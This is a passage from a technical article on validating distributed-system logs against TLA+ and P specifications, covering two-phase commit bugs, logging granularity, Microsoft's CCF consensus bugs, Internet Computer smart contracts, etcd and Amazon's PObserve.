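Cirstea and colleagues tested their method on a version of a transaction manager that counts "Prepared" messages instead of storing which resource managers are prepared. It commits when the count equals the number of resource managers. This works as long as each resource manager sends the message only once. But a resource manager that gets no reply before a timeout sends "Prepared" again, and the transaction manager counts it twice.

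By default, the published program, *Two Phase* (lbinria), runs with two resource managers. If we call them `rm-1` and `rm-2`, a faulty run could produce this log:

| Line | Logged event | Program's counter | `tmPrepared` in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RMPrepare(rm-1) | 0 | empty |
| 2 | TMRcvPrepared(rm-1) | 1 | rm-1 |
| 3 | TMRcvPrepared(rm-1) | 2 | rm-1 |
| 4 | TMCommit | 2 | no matching step |

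Here `rm-2` is still working, and `rm-1` has sent its message twice. Line 3 matches, because the specification lets the transaction manager receive the same message again, and adding `rm-1` to a set that already contains it has no effect. Matching fails at line 4:

```
{"clock": 4, "event": "TMCommit",
 "msgs": [{"op": "AddElement", "path": [],
           "args": [{"type": "Commit"}]}]}
```

This entry would be fine in a correct run, but it fails here because `TMCommit` requires `tmPrepared = RM`, and `rm-2` is not in `tmPrepared`. The fix is to store the names of the resource managers instead of counting messages.

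As with the approval gate, a monitor for the main invariant would miss this bug. The invariant forbids one resource manager from aborting while another commits. Here `rm-2` receives an order to commit unfinished work, but no resource manager aborts, so the invariant still holds.

The same bug can lead to false acceptance in a slightly different run. Suppose `rm-2` has also sent "Prepared", but the network has delayed its message. The transaction manager again counts `rm-1` twice and commits too early. If the log contains only event names, it shows two `RMPrepare` events, two `TMRcvPrepared` events and a `TMCommit`. The specification allows this sequence if the second message came from `rm-2`, so TLC accepts the log. If the log also includes the sender of each message, TLC rejects it.

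TLC can reject the run in the table from event names alone, because `rm-2` has not sent any message that could account for line 3. In an experiment with 16 resource managers, Cirstea and colleagues detected the counter bug from event names in less than a minute.

### How much to log

Gaps in the log also give TLC more possibilities to search. Cirstea and colleagues counted the distinct states that TLC explored for correct runs of two programs, two-phase commit and a key-value store in which several agents run transactions. These are some of their results:

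| Program | Log lines | Variables and events | Variables only | Variables and some events | Events with arguments | Event names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit, 4 resource managers | 17 | 19 | 211 / 35 | 19 | 48 / 22 | 246 / 58 |
| Commit, 8 | 33 | 35 | 8,000 / 73 | 35 | 640 / 42 | 22,000 / 695 |
| Commit, 12 | 73 | 74 | – / 209 | 74 | 11,000 / 86 | 2.5 million / 27,000 |
| Commit, 16 | 90 | 91 | – / 270 | 91 | 205,000 / 107 | – / 557,000 |
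| Store, 4 agents, 10 keys | 109 | 111 | – / 158 | 13,000 / 149 | 111 | – / 35,000 |
| Store, 12 agents, 10 keys | 295 | 297 | – / 423 | 678,000 / 411 | 297 | – / 300,000 |
| Store, 12 agents, 20 keys | 308 | 310 | – / 552 | – / 538 | 310 | – / – |

Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for breadth-first search and the second for depth-first search. A single number applies to both, and a dash means that TLC didn't finish within an hour on a laptop. "Some events" means the transaction manager's events in two-phase commit, and the start and end of each transaction in the store.

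With a complete log, TLC explores barely more states than the log has lines, but a well-chosen part of the information can work equally well. In the store, the events and their arguments determine all the variables, so also logging the variables saves no work. In two-phase commit, the resource managers' events are unnecessary if the log contains the variables and the transaction manager's events. Checking a log that contains only event names quickly becomes impractical.

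Breadth-first search, TLC's default, checks every possible match for one log line before moving to the next. Depth-first search follows one possible match as far as it can, backtracks when it can't match the next line, and stops once it has matched the whole log. With 16 resource managers and a log that records events with their arguments, depth-first search explores 107 states instead of 205,000.

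However, all the logs in the table come from correct runs. To reject a log, TLC has to rule out every possibility, whatever the search order, so depth-first search helps only if *S* and *T* overlap, as Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024) note in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*. A sparse log of a faulty run can therefore still take very long to check.

A log that TLC can match quickly may be a weak test. For the approval gate from the first section, suppose the runtime logs each proposal with its arguments, but logs only the call's identifier for approvals and executions. This determines all four variables, so TLC follows a single path. Suppose a reviewer then approves the cancellation of order 123, but a bug makes the runtime cancel order 124. TLC accepts the log because it infers the executed arguments from the proposal. To catch the bug, the runtime must also log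 the arguments it actually executed. The specification already determines what these should be, so TLC can detect a contradiction if the logged arguments differ.

Cirstea and colleagues get the most reliable results by logging as many variables and events as possible. This need not take much code. Chamayou and colleagues list only 11 log statements to record messages, role changes, configuration changes and advances of the commit point in etcd, a widely used key-value store. They also recommend logging the messages that the test environment drops on purpose, so that TLC doesn't have to try different possibilities for which ones were lost.

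### Finding the cause of a rejection

TLC can't produce a counterexample for a rejected log as it can for a violated invariant, because rejection means that no behaviour in *S* fits the log. A single behaviour that gets stuck at line 50 doesn't prove this, since another may still reach the end.

For the same reason, TLC can't simply report every dead end as an error, or check that `l` always reaches the end of the log. Either check could reject a log that matches along another path. Cirstea and colleagues also considered having TLC check the opposite claim, that it can never process the whole log. If the log matched, TLC would disprove the claim by printing a matching behaviour, but otherwise the claim would be true and TLC would print nothing to help the engineer.

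They instead check a condition after the search has finished:

```
TraceAccepted ==
    TLCGet("stats").diameter - 1 = Len(Trace)
```

The diameter here is the number of states on the longest path that TLC found. Every step increases `l`, so a path can't loop, and a path that matches *n* lines has *n* + 1 states. In the counter example, TLC matches three of the four lines, so the diameter is 4. The check fails because 4 − 1 is less than the number of lines in the log, which is 4.

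The engineer then looks at the longest matching prefix, here lines 1 to 3, and at the line after it. The TLA+ debugger can stop there and show which part of the formula is false, in this case `tmPrepared = RM`.

The program may have gone wrong before the line where matching fails. If the log is sparse, TLC can get past a faulty step by filling in a wrong value, then fail at a later line that contradicts it. Merz would like the tools to show all the failed candidates, not just the longest.

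TLC also leaves everything after the failure unchecked, as it did with MongoDB's fuzzer trace. Silaş and Crăciun's Kubernetes monitor keeps checking after a violation. It applies each logged event to its model of the cluster, even if the policy forbids it, and raises an alert if the event adds a new violation. They class this as policy monitoring rather than conformance checking because the monitor doesn't require each step to be an action of the original specification.

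### Steps of different sizes

A log can also fail to match because the program and the specification divide the same work into different steps. Cirstea and colleagues encountered this with EWD 998, an algorithm that detects when all the computers in a network have finished their work. One computer, the initiator, sends out a token that the others pass around. When the token returns, the initiator uses it to decide whether every computer has finished.

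According to *EWD998ChanTrace.md*, Markus Kuppe translated an existing TLA+ specification into Java in two hours. The program logged each message when a node sent it and again when the receiving node took it out of its inbox. Logging messages in the separate thread that accepted them from the network would have put some entries in the wrong order. Kuppe also added vector clocks. Each node keeps the latest count it has of every node's events and attaches these counts to its messages, so a script can place each receipt after the corresponding send.

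In the specification, the token moves from one node to the next in a single step, but the program logged a send and a receive as separate events. Kuppe first dealt with this by adding a stuttering step, which only moves to the next log line, to the trace specification. In the later version that Cirstea and colleagues describe, the program logs only the send.

The log was also missing a step. In the specification, a node first becomes inactive (`Deactivate`) and then passes the token (`PassToken`). The program did both but logged only the second, so TLC rejected the log because a seemingly active node had passed the token. Composing the two actions solved this. The composition of actions *A* and *B* holds between states *s* and *u* if there is a state *t* such that *A* leads from *s* to *t* and *B* leads from *t* to *u*. The log doesn't have to contain *t*. TLC didn't support composition at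 the time, so Kuppe wrote the combined action by hand.

Kuppe later made the program log both steps, which is better where possible. The composed action assumes that a node has become inactive whenever it passes the token. If a bug made a node pass the token while still active, TLC would accept that step. Stuttering steps carry a similar risk, because TLC checks little about a log line that it matches to a step that changes nothing.

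Sometimes a program has a good reason to combine steps that its specification separates. When a node in a Raft system receives new log entries from a leader with a higher election term, it may update its term and append the entries in one step, while the Raft specification has a separate action for each. The program can log two steps in succession, or the trace specification can include an action that composes the two, which also documents the difference. Cirstea and colleagues argue that this would have resolved the two mismatches that Mocket's developers attributed to mistakes in the Raft specification. They regard the supposed mistakes as a common way of writing TLA+.

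Two-phase commit needs a stuttering step when a resource manager sends "Prepared" again. `RMPrepare` requires the state "working", so a second `RMPrepare` in the log would make TLC reject a correct run. The program can leave the resend out of the log, as in the example above, or log the unchanged values without naming an event.

After Kuppe had dealt with the differences in step size for EWD 998, he found more substantial ones. The program let a node send a message to itself, which was harmless but not allowed by the specification, so Kuppe changed the program. TLC also found a real bug after exploring about 10,000 states in about 30 seconds. The initiator started another round of the token although the previous round had already shown that every node was finished. Kuppe's first fix was wrong, which trace validation revealed immediately. The corrected program has since passed the check on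 thousands of traces.

*OmniLink* makes it easier to choose logging points in programs with many threads. The program logs a start and an end time for each operation instead of a single moment. If one operation ends before another starts, their order is fixed, and if they overlap, the tool tries both orders. It can also split an operation into several smaller steps. Hackett and colleagues, including Jesse Davis, who worked on the MongoDB experiments, applied the tool to MongoDB's storage component, WiredTiger. They also found a previously unknown bug in a separate data structure, whose developers confirmed it. The method depends on precise clocks, and they have not yet evaluated it on distributed systems.

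Even reading the clock can hide bugs caused by memory reordering, because it prevents the processor from moving memory accesses across that point. *OmniLink* therefore lets a thread run several operations in a burst and log only the start of the first and the end of the last.

### Choosing executions to check

A trace is finite, so trace validation can't test liveness. If the log of a two-phase commit ends before any decision, the transaction manager may have stopped forever or may have been about to commit. Similarly, an engineer can't tell from an agent runtime's log that a waiting tool call will never get an answer. The engineer can test whether the answer arrives within ten minutes, but that is a stricter property.

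The counter bug appears only if a resource manager resends its message, so every run on a fast, reliable network could pass. Cirstea and colleagues vary message delays and failures at random to get more diverse traces. Kuppe, in *Trace Validation*, considers the limited coverage acceptable if the executions are diverse enough, and reports that about a dozen executions were enough to find two data-loss problems in a Microsoft system. Chamayou and colleagues still list how to generate diverse traces as an open question. One idea is to measure which parts of the specification the traces cover and direct further tests at the rest.

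Chamayou and colleagues found divergences in all seven systems they examined. In a Raft program, a division that should have rounded up let a candidate win an election without a majority. A key-value store was supposed to give each transaction a snapshot of the data, but to avoid copying, it kept only the transaction's own changes. According to Cirstea and colleagues, a transaction could therefore update a key that another agent had added after the transaction began, which the specification forbids. The bug appears only in runs where another agent commits the key at the right moment.

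## Continuous checking at Microsoft and the Internet Computer

The Microsoft team whose success Davis cites, which develops the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), now validates traces automatically as part of the tests for each code change. Engineers at the Internet Computer, a blockchain, added a similar check after a colleague accidentally reintroduced a variant of a bug they had fixed a few weeks earlier.

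### A protocol that had moved away from Raft

CCF is an open-source platform for cloud applications whose users don't want to trust the operators of the machines. The application runs on several nodes, inside protected areas of their processors, and records its transactions in a ledger that outsiders can audit. Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger is built on CCF.

The nodes have to agree on the order of transactions even when some of them crash. CCF's protocol for this started out as Raft, in which, as in MongoDB's server, an elected leader sends new log entries to its followers. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, list what the developers have since changed. Among other things:

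- The leader regularly adds a signature that covers the whole log so far. An entry counts as committed only when a later signature is committed too.
- Nodes send one-way messages, so a node that receives a reply doesn't know which of its messages the reply answers.
- The leader assumes that a follower has received new entries as soon as it has sent them, and corrects this if the follower objects.
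- CCF has its own procedure for replacing nodes while the system is running.

Most of these changes look small, but they interact, and the published arguments for Raft's correctness no longer cover the modified protocol. The team therefore adapted Raft's original TLA+ specification to CCF. The adapted specification has 17 actions, 13 variables and 1,134 lines. Its main requirement is that two nodes never commit different entries at the same position in the log. The team also checks 27 other properties.

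CCF has about 63,000 lines of C++, about 2,200 of which implement the consensus protocol. The developers merge 16 changes in an average week and publish a minor version or patch every 11 days. Rewriting the system to allow a full proof was not feasible, and a one-off comparison of code and specification would soon have been out of date.

Before the team began validating traces in spring 2023, it had good reason to doubt that the code matched the specification. Different people had worked on each, and they understood the protocol differently. In *Reasoning about Distributed Protocols with Smart Casual Verification*, Howard recalls that the team sometimes found bugs in the specification that the code didn't have, and vice versa.

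### The test driver and the trace specification

CCF already had a test driver for the consensus code. It runs the real code of several nodes, one step at a time and in a fixed order, and replaces the rest of CCF with simple stand-ins. It can also delay, reorder or drop messages and cut nodes off from each other. The team had written 13 scenarios for it by hand. They had also tried to generate scenarios at random, but this failed because the random scenarios rarely led to interesting behaviour.

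With this driver, the team avoided much of the trouble that MongoDB's engineers had with locks and clocks, because all nodes share one clock and no other node can act while one is being logged. The team added 15 log statements at the points where a node sends or receives a message or changes its role, for example from candidate to leader. These statements record the length of a node's log but not its entries, because including the entries would make the traces far too large. Adding the log statements and improving the driver took about one day.

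The trace specification has about 400 lines and matches these traces to the consensus specification as described in the previous section. Most of the difficulty was in places where the code and the specification divide the work differently. The team had to compose the two Raft actions for a new term and new entries, and also deal with lost messages, which the driver didn't log. The trace specification therefore lets any messages disappear from the network before each step. If a bug made a node discard a message before logging its receipt, TLC could treat the message as lost and miss the bug.

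Resent messages were another problem. The original specification represents the network as a set, so sending the same message twice has no effect. The trace specification counts the copies instead. The team later used this part of the specification to check how the protocol handles networks that reorder, duplicate or lose messages.

The team spent about two engineer-months, spread over four months, getting a trace specification that accepted most of the traces. Writing the text was a minor part of the work, and much of the time went into extending TLC with features such as action composition and depth-first search, and into finding out whether each mismatch came from the code, the specification or both. The team often had to reread the Raft paper or ask the engineers who knew CCF best. It made 88 commits to the trace specification and 107 changes to the consensus specification.

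MongoDB's engineers had given up after ten weeks, so they and the CCF team did similar amounts of work with very different results. Howard and colleagues, like Cirstea and colleagues, point out that MongoDB's engineers didn't infer missing values or compose actions. That probably explains part of the difference, but CCF also had a driver that controlled every step, and its team included Kuppe, who could add missing features to TLC. Another team may have neither advantage, although it can now use the extended tools.

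### What runs on each change

CCF's continuous integration pipeline, which automatically builds and tests proposed changes, runs the driver's scenarios and has TLC check the traces. If a developer changes the protocol code and a trace no longer matches the specification, the check fails and the developer has to find the cause. This requires some knowledge of TLA+, and Microsoft trained the team in a recurring two-day workshop. Chamayou and colleagues say that trace validation helps keep the code and the specification in sync even if the engineers who change the code don't know TLA+, but they also list the need for TLA+ expertise as a limitation.

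The pipeline also checks the specification itself, because a trace that matches a faulty specification gives little assurance. Exhaustive model checking was too slow unless the team severely limited the specification. According to Howard, it can take days with larger numbers of requests, terms and configurations. The team therefore relies on simulation, in which TLC follows random behaviours up to a set length until a time limit is reached. Failures are so frequent in purely random behaviours that the system makes little progress, so the team manually lowered the probability of failure. The team also tried choosing the probabilities with machine learning, but this covered no more than the manual settings.

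Simulation explores about a million states of the specification per minute, compared with about a thousand states per minute for CCF's end-to-end tests. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests run the real code. Exploring many states of the specification is informative about the code because trace validation checks the code against the specification.

These checks do not cover CCF in production. The compiler leaves the log statements out of production builds, which avoids slowing them down, so a situation that occurs only in a customer's deployment never produces a trace. Silaş and Crăciun describe CCF's validation as mainly offline, in controlled test environments. Checking production logs requires a different set-up, which Amazon has tried.

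### Six consensus bugs

The work exposed six serious bugs in the consensus protocol, and the team fixed all of them before any customer reported a problem. Five could violate safety, and one could stop the system from making progress.

Exhaustive model checking found the first, *Incorrect election quorum tally*, after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. While CCF is replacing nodes, a new leader needs a majority in each of the old and new configurations, but the code counted votes across the union of the two. Suppose nodes 4 to 7 are replacing nodes 1 to 3. Node 4 could become leader with the votes of nodes 4 to 7, which are four of the seven nodes in the union. If nodes 1 and 2 hadn't yet received the new configuration, node 1 could also become leader in the same term with two of the three votes in the old configuration, so the term would have two leaders.

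The vote count was correct when the developers first wrote it, but they didn't update it properly when they added reconfiguration. The bug did no harm in practice because CCF's operators had always added or removed one node at a time. The team reproduced the bug in tests, fixed it, and invested more in TLA+ as a result.

A person found the bug *Commit advance for previous term* by reading the code while estimating the work needed to align it with the specification. In Raft, a leader may not commit an entry from an earlier term just because a majority of nodes have it, since a later leader could still overwrite it. The leader must first get a majority to accept an entry from its own term. CCF's code lacked this condition, and the repair went wrong, as described below.

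Trace validation started the discovery of *Commit advance on AE-NACK* and led directly to two more bugs. The first of these, *Truncation from early AE*, involves AppendEntries (AE), the message a leader uses to send log entries. A follower whose log doesn't match the leader's rejects the message and includes an estimate of the last position where the logs agree. The leader can't tell this estimate from one in an old rejection that arrives late, so it may resend entries the follower already has. The follower's code could mistake these for conflicting entries and delete part of its log, including committed entries.

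This bug had been in the code for some time, and the existing scenarios had triggered it. They passed because a scenario checks its assertions only at certain points and these assertions were too weak, but the traces from the same runs failed validation. When the team wrote a separate scenario to reproduce the bug, the fault appeared after 305 events. In the corrected code, a follower deletes entries only if they conflict with the leader's.

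While fixing this, the team discovered the bug *Inaccurate AE-ACK*, again through trace validation. When a follower accepts entries from a leader's message, it replies with how far its log matches the leader's. The code could report the end of the follower's log, even if the last entries hadn't come with that message and disagreed with the leader's log. After the fix, the follower reports no position beyond the last entry in the message.

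Simulation found the sixth bug, *Premature node retirement*, but only after the team had made the specification more realistic. A node that leaves the system has to keep responding until every possible future leader is certain to have a record of its retirement. In CCF, a retiring node could stop responding too early, which could leave the remaining nodes permanently unable to make progress.

At first, the test driver imitated reconfiguration only roughly, and the specification simplified it in a similar way. Traces from such a driver can match the specification even though both omit some of the real system's behavior. The team knew about this gap and closed it by improving the driver, the scenarios and the specification together. Trace validation thus helped produce a specification in which simulation could detect a failure to make progress, which trace validation can't detect itself.

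### From a rejected trace to a confirmed bug

*Commit advance on AE-NACK* shows how the different checks depend on one another. An "AE-NACK" is the message a follower sends to reject new entries. A CCF leader keeps a number called `matchIndex` for each follower, which is the last position up to which it has confirmed that the follower's log matches its own. The leader uses these numbers to determine which entries a majority of nodes have, and so how far it can advance its commit point.

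In a recorded trace, `matchIndex` decreased after a rejection, but the specification required it to stay unchanged, so TLC found no allowed behaviour that matched the trace. The team attributed the mismatch to an optimization from the Raft paper. CCF's developers had implemented it too aggressively, reusing `matchIndex` when processing rejections.

The mismatch might have seemed harmless on its own, because a lower `matchIndex` means that the leader assumes less about a follower. The team changed one line of the specification so that a rejection could lower `matchIndex`, as it could in the code.

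The engineers then reran the simulation on the corrected specification, and TLC found a 34-state counterexample to one of the main correctness properties. To find out whether the real code would behave the same way, they translated the counterexample by hand into a 150-line test. The test confirmed that a leader could wrongly advance its commit point after a rejection, and so treat entries as permanent when they might still be lost.

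The engineers also noticed that a figure in the Raft paper implies `matchIndex` should never decrease except after an election. They added this as a property, and model checking produced a shorter counterexample. They could fix the code quickly because they had a test that reproduced the bug and a specification to check the fix against.

The one-line change made the specification fit faulty code, which is one of the ways listed in the first section that a conformance check can lose its value. It was useful here because the team changed only the specification's description of the system's behavior and left the requirements alone. The specification then contained the bug, and TLC could find it. If the team had stopped once the trace matched, the check would have passed on every later change with the bug still in place. If it had also weakened the violated property, even the simulation would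 have succeeded.

Chamayou and colleagues describe this sequence as a general procedure. When a trace fails, the engineers add the missing detail to the specification, TLC searches the new specification for violations, and the engineers turn any counterexample into a test of the code. They note that the counterexample is usually much shorter than the trace, which makes the bug easier to understand. A specialist in formal methods found and diagnosed this bug, while CCF's own engineers found and diagnosed *Truncation from early AE*.

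### A fix that passed every test

After finding *Commit advance for previous term*, the team confirmed the bug with a test based on an example in the Raft paper. The code keeps a list of the positions that a leader may commit, which in CCF are the positions of signatures. The first fix emptied this list whenever a node became leader, so that the node could no longer commit signatures from earlier terms. The existing and amended tests all passed, and the team merged the fix.

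The fix was wrong because other code relied on the list containing every signature in the log, a requirement nobody had written down. Several months later, the team had to add the list to the specification so that traces would match. Simulation then found a safety violation caused by the fix. The team developed a second fix, tested it, and checked it with TLC.

Howard and colleagues conclude that even deterministic tests can't guarantee that a change is correct, and they consider it luck that the first fix caused no incident in production. The case also shows that a specification can only be used to check a fix if it includes what the fix changes. Running TLC when the team merged the first fix would not have helped, because the specification didn't represent the list accurately. The team later had to add this detail to match traces, and model checking then became useful for that part of the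 code.

Howard and colleagues had tested the code extensively, so they were surprised by how many bugs they first noticed while writing the specification and aligning it with the code. Engineers often suspected a piece of code but couldn't work out on a whiteboard whether it caused a violation, especially with several reconfigurations and failures at once. They could use TLC to find out. It is therefore hard to say how many of the bugs careful reading alone would have found, though the wrong fix is good evidence that it would have missed some.

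### Writing the specification first

Once the specification matched the code, the team began to use it for design. For a new message that lets a retiring leader nominate its successor, the code had to follow the specification.

The team wrote a second specification, which describes what clients of CCF can observe. It has 375 lines and only two variables, one for the messages between clients and the service and one for the logs of successive leaders. Applying trace validation to it took about one engineer-week, spread over two weeks, and CCF's own engineers did almost all of it. It helped that the specification was simpler, that they had written it with the code in mind, and that TLC already had the necessary features. They also didn't have to add log statements, because they could record traces by sending requests to CCF's public interface.

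Model checking of this specification found a surprising behaviour in four seconds. A client's read could miss a committed write, because an old leader that had not yet detected that it had been replaced could still serve reads. The team decided to keep this behaviour, since most applications can tolerate it, and to use the specification to explain the guarantee more clearly. A violated property can lead to a change in the documentation instead of the code, as long as someone makes that choice deliberately.

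### A verified model and a changed contract

The Internet Computer runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold and transfer money. Each contract handles one message at a time. If it calls another contract, it can handle other messages while it waits for the reply, and these may change its data. The resulting bugs are called reentrancy bugs. In *Combating Reentrancy Bugs on Sharded Blockchains*, Marić, Künzler and colleagues (2025) report that 10 of 15 important contracts had such bugs of medium or high severity before release, even though experts had written the contracts.

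One of these contracts issues ckBTC, a token backed one-to-one by Bitcoin. A user deposits bitcoins and notifies the contract, which looks for deposits that it hasn't used yet, asks a separate ledger to create the same amount of ckBTC, and marks the deposits as used when the ledger replies. If the user sends two notifications at about the same time, a simplified version of the contract can behave like this:

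| Step | Deposits marked as used | ckBTC requested for a deposit of 1 BTC |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 |
| Call A finds the deposit and asks for ckBTC | none | 1 |
| Call B finds the same deposit and asks for ckBTC | none | 2 |
| Call A receives the reply and marks the deposit | the deposit | 2 |
| Call B receives the reply and marks the deposit | the deposit | 2 |

The developers prevented this with a lock for each user, which makes the contract refuse a second notification while it is processing the first. Marić modelled the contract in TLA+ and used TLC to check that the bitcoins under its control always cover the ckBTC in circulation. The first model took about three weeks. TLC took around a day to check it with two notifications, two withdrawals, two users and three satoshis (the smallest unit of Bitcoin) in total. These limits are tiny, but Marić and colleagues have not yet found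 a reentrancy bug that TLC missed because of them.

In *Yet more code conformance checking*, Marić (2025) recalls that TLC had found a bug in this contract that could have cost millions. The developers fixed it, TLC verified the model, and Marić went through the model with the lead engineer to make sure it matched the code. A couple of weeks later, someone adding a new feature accidentally introduced a variation of the same bug.

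By then, Marić considered the model finished and was no longer following changes to the code. TLC would still have reported success, since the model hadn't changed. A manual security review caught the bug at the last minute. The model had been correct and carefully compared with the code, but only for an earlier version of the contract.

### Checking one step at a time

Marić then looked for a lightweight way to keep the models consistent with the code, since the team lacked the resources to verify the code itself. The MongoDB paper was discouraging, but Marić had written the models after the code and followed it closely, so there were fewer differences to overcome. The first contracts to get the new check were those that govern the platform, for example by deciding on software upgrades.

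In test builds, macros in the contracts' Rust code record the state before and after each step. When a test ends, a program checks whether the specification allows each recorded step on its own, but not whether the whole trace is a behaviour of the specification. Tests can therefore begin in a prepared state instead of the specification's initial state, and the log doesn't need to include what other contracts or users do between the steps.

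Marić uses Apalache for this, a model checker that translates a specification into formulas for a constraint solver. TLC would have trouble with conditions such as "there is a number between 1 and the maximum", because it would try every number. The maximum may be 3 in model checking but enormous in a realistic test. For a recorded step from state *s* to state *t*, the program generates a small model that starts in *s* and can move only to *t*, and only if the original specification allows that step. Apalache then checks whether the model is stuck in *s*. If it is, the code has taken a step that the specification forbids. The check also catches a step that changes nothing where the specification requires a change.

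Such a check can reveal the cause of a reentrancy bug even if the test never triggers the bug. Suppose a developer removes the lock from the ckBTC contract. In a test with a single notification, the contract would still create the right amount of ckBTC. But the specification requires the user to be locked after the first step, and the recorded state would show no lock. TLC has already explored the dangerous orders of messages in the model, so the tests only need to show that each piece of code still does what the model assumes.

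Marić calls the check a best-effort approach that isn't really sound. As at CCF, it covers only what the tests execute. It also accepts any recorded state as a starting point, including states that a correct system could never reach. For example, suppose an agent runtime with the approval gate from the first section restarts, and a bug restores a waiting cancellation with the status "approved" although nobody has approved it. If the code that restores saved runs has no logging, the next recorded step starts with an approved call and executes it. That step passes because the specification allows `Execute` for a call with this status. Validating the whole trace would catch the bug, because no allowed behaviour leads to an approved call without an entry in `approvals`. Checking the invariant separately in each recorded state would also catch it.

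The method is also slow, because Apalache has to start up and process a new model for every recorded step. Marić finds the speed just about bearable in continuous integration. Storing results for steps that have already passed would help, as would Apalache's server mode, which avoids the repeated start-up. Igor Konnov, one of Apalache's developers, says the tool gets a little maintenance but no new features. A team that adopts such a check therefore has to maintain the tools as well as its specifications.

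### Trace validation in etcd

The CCF work also inspired a similar attempt at etcd, the key-value store where Kubernetes keeps its data. *TLA+ spec and trace validation for raft consensus algorithm in etcd implementation*, a November 2023 proposal by joshuazh-x, covers etcd's Raft library, which many other projects also use. The contributor wrote the specification to match the existing code, checked it with TLC, and added log statements that the compiler includes only on request. One maintainer welcomed the idea because a specification integrated with the code "will not rot".

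The maintainers merged the work in April 2024. By that January, joshuazh-x had found no new bugs with it (*TLA+ Trace validation*, 2024), which isn't surprising for a mature library and a specification derived from its code. At a maintainer's request, the contributor showed that the specification could reproduce a known bug that could make etcd lose data. Chamayou and colleagues later listed an inefficiency among the results, but no safety violation.

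The review also found problems with the checks themselves. When one maintainer ran the validation script, it rejected the example trace supplied with it. Another reviewer ran the TLC model checker, which reported no errors, but it had explored only one state because the initial configuration was missing. An automatic check that looked only for the success message would have passed. Checking the number of states explored, or planting a bug that TLC must catch, would reveal that a run had tested almost nothing.

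Crashes also caused difficulty, because a node might save its trace but only part of its data before failing. The trace would then record changes that the restarted node no longer has. The contributor planned to make the trace specification allow several possible outcomes, and later added a test that produces traces from a cluster with random faults.

It is unclear whether anyone at etcd still validates traces regularly. The maintainers postponed adding trace validation to continuous integration and discussed who would look after the specification. One suggested moving it to a separate repository with its own maintainers, while another wanted to keep it with the code for now. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) confirms that the library still ships with the log statements. Researchers also still use the specification, and *TLAPS-Bench* includes an AI agent's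 proof, based on etcd's Raft specification, that two servers never lead in the same term. Neither fact shows that the current code conforms to the specification. Etcd's maintainers have also added robustness tests that run a whole cluster in a deterministic simulator, where they can reproduce any failure exactly. The simulator would be a good source of traces, much like CCF's test driver, if someone maintained the specification.

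## Amazon's production logs and executable models

In 2015, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) didn't know whether their code implemented the designs they had verified. AWS has since developed two ways to test this. A tool called PObserve checks logs, including production logs, against formally stated properties. For some components, engineers also write a small executable model and run it beside the production code on the same random inputs. They built Cedar, a language for access rules, this way, and AWS now uses Cedar to decide which tools an AI agent may call.

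### Verified designs and untested code

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that engineers had applied TLA+ to ten large systems. In one algorithm, reviews had missed a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the algorithm, and the TLA+ model checker, TLC, then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC showed that the bug could still occur through a different sequence of steps. The team then wrote a stronger fix, which passed model checking.

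The specifications stayed useful after launch. When an engineer added a DynamoDB feature for moving data between data centres, they extended the existing specification, and TLC found a subtle bug in the first design.

In all these cases TLC checked a design. The engineers knew of no tool that could compare a specification with code as large and complex as Amazon's. As a partial substitute, they recommended using a specification's invariants to write better assertions, which are checks that a program makes on itself while it runs. In an agent runtime with the approval gate from the first section, the code that calls a tool could assert that someone has approved this call with these arguments. That would stop a cancellation that a faulty approval check had let through. But an assertion covers only a small, local part of an invariant. A server can't assert that no other server has committed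 a different entry, because it can't read the other servers' memory.

### Communicating state machines

The 2015 account reports that engineers at all levels learned TLA+ in two to three weeks. But Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers beyond the first teams struggled with it, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than a programming language.

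Many AWS teams now use P instead of TLA+. In P, an engineer describes each component as a state machine that receives events, changes its state and sends events to other machines. Amazon's developers mostly build services that exchange messages, so they already think in these terms. As with TLA+, a model checker then searches for orders of events that violate a property. P began at Microsoft, where a team used it for the Windows 8 USB drivers, and AWS has developed it since 2019.

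The best-known use of P at Amazon concerns S3, its storage service. S3 originally offered only eventual consistency, so a read shortly after a write could return the old data. Since December 2020, S3 has guaranteed strong read-after-write consistency: a read that starts after a write has succeeded returns the result of that write or of a newer one. This required the team to change the protocols of S3's index, which records where each object's data is stored. The team eliminated several design bugs by modelling these protocols in P, and used the model to check risky optimizations before adopting them.

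P's *Case Studies* quotes Amazon's Werner Vogels, who wanted a system that is "provably correct", not just "probably correct". The P model supports that claim for the design, but the team needed other evidence that the deployed code followed the design. Vogels mentions a variety of techniques. In a smaller project on software updates for connected devices, engineers found three bugs in the P model that pointed to possible faults in the implementation.

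### From a log line to a verdict

According to P's documentation, service teams kept asking how to connect a verified design with the code Amazon ships. In response, the P team built PObserve in 2023. It checks the logs a service already writes against properties written in P. Engineers supply the properties and a log parser, but don't have to add instrumentation.

S3's guarantee makes a good example, although the log format and the property below are invented. Suppose the service numbers the versions of each object, and a server logs this line when a write succeeds:

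```
12:00:01.120 server=a op=PUT key=report version=7 status=ok
```

The parser turns the line into an event, here `eWriteDone` with the version number 7 and the timestamp. A sequencer merges the events from all servers into one stream, sorted by time. Another component then passes each event to the monitors that observe events of that type. A monitor for a single object could look like this:

```
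spec ReadAfterWrite observes eWriteDone, eReadStart, eReadDone {
  var newest: int;
  var required: map[int, int];

  start state Watching {
    on eWriteDone do (version: int) {
      if (version > newest) { newest = version; }
    }
    on eReadStart do (id: int) {
      required[id] = newest;
    }
    on eReadDone do (r: (id: int, version: int)) {
      assert r.version >= required[r.id], "stale read";
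    }
  }
}
```

The monitor is itself a state machine, with a single state called `Watching`. The variable `newest` holds the newest version whose write has succeeded. When a read starts, the monitor stores this number in `required` as the oldest version that the read may return. When the read finishes, the monitor compares the returned version with the stored one. Two more log lines lead to a verdict:

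| Time | Event | `newest` | `required` for read 52 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:01.120 | write of version 7 succeeds | 7 | – | – |
| 12:00:01.300 | read 52 starts | 7 | 7 | – |
| 12:00:01.340 | read 52 returns version 6 | 7 | 7 | violation |

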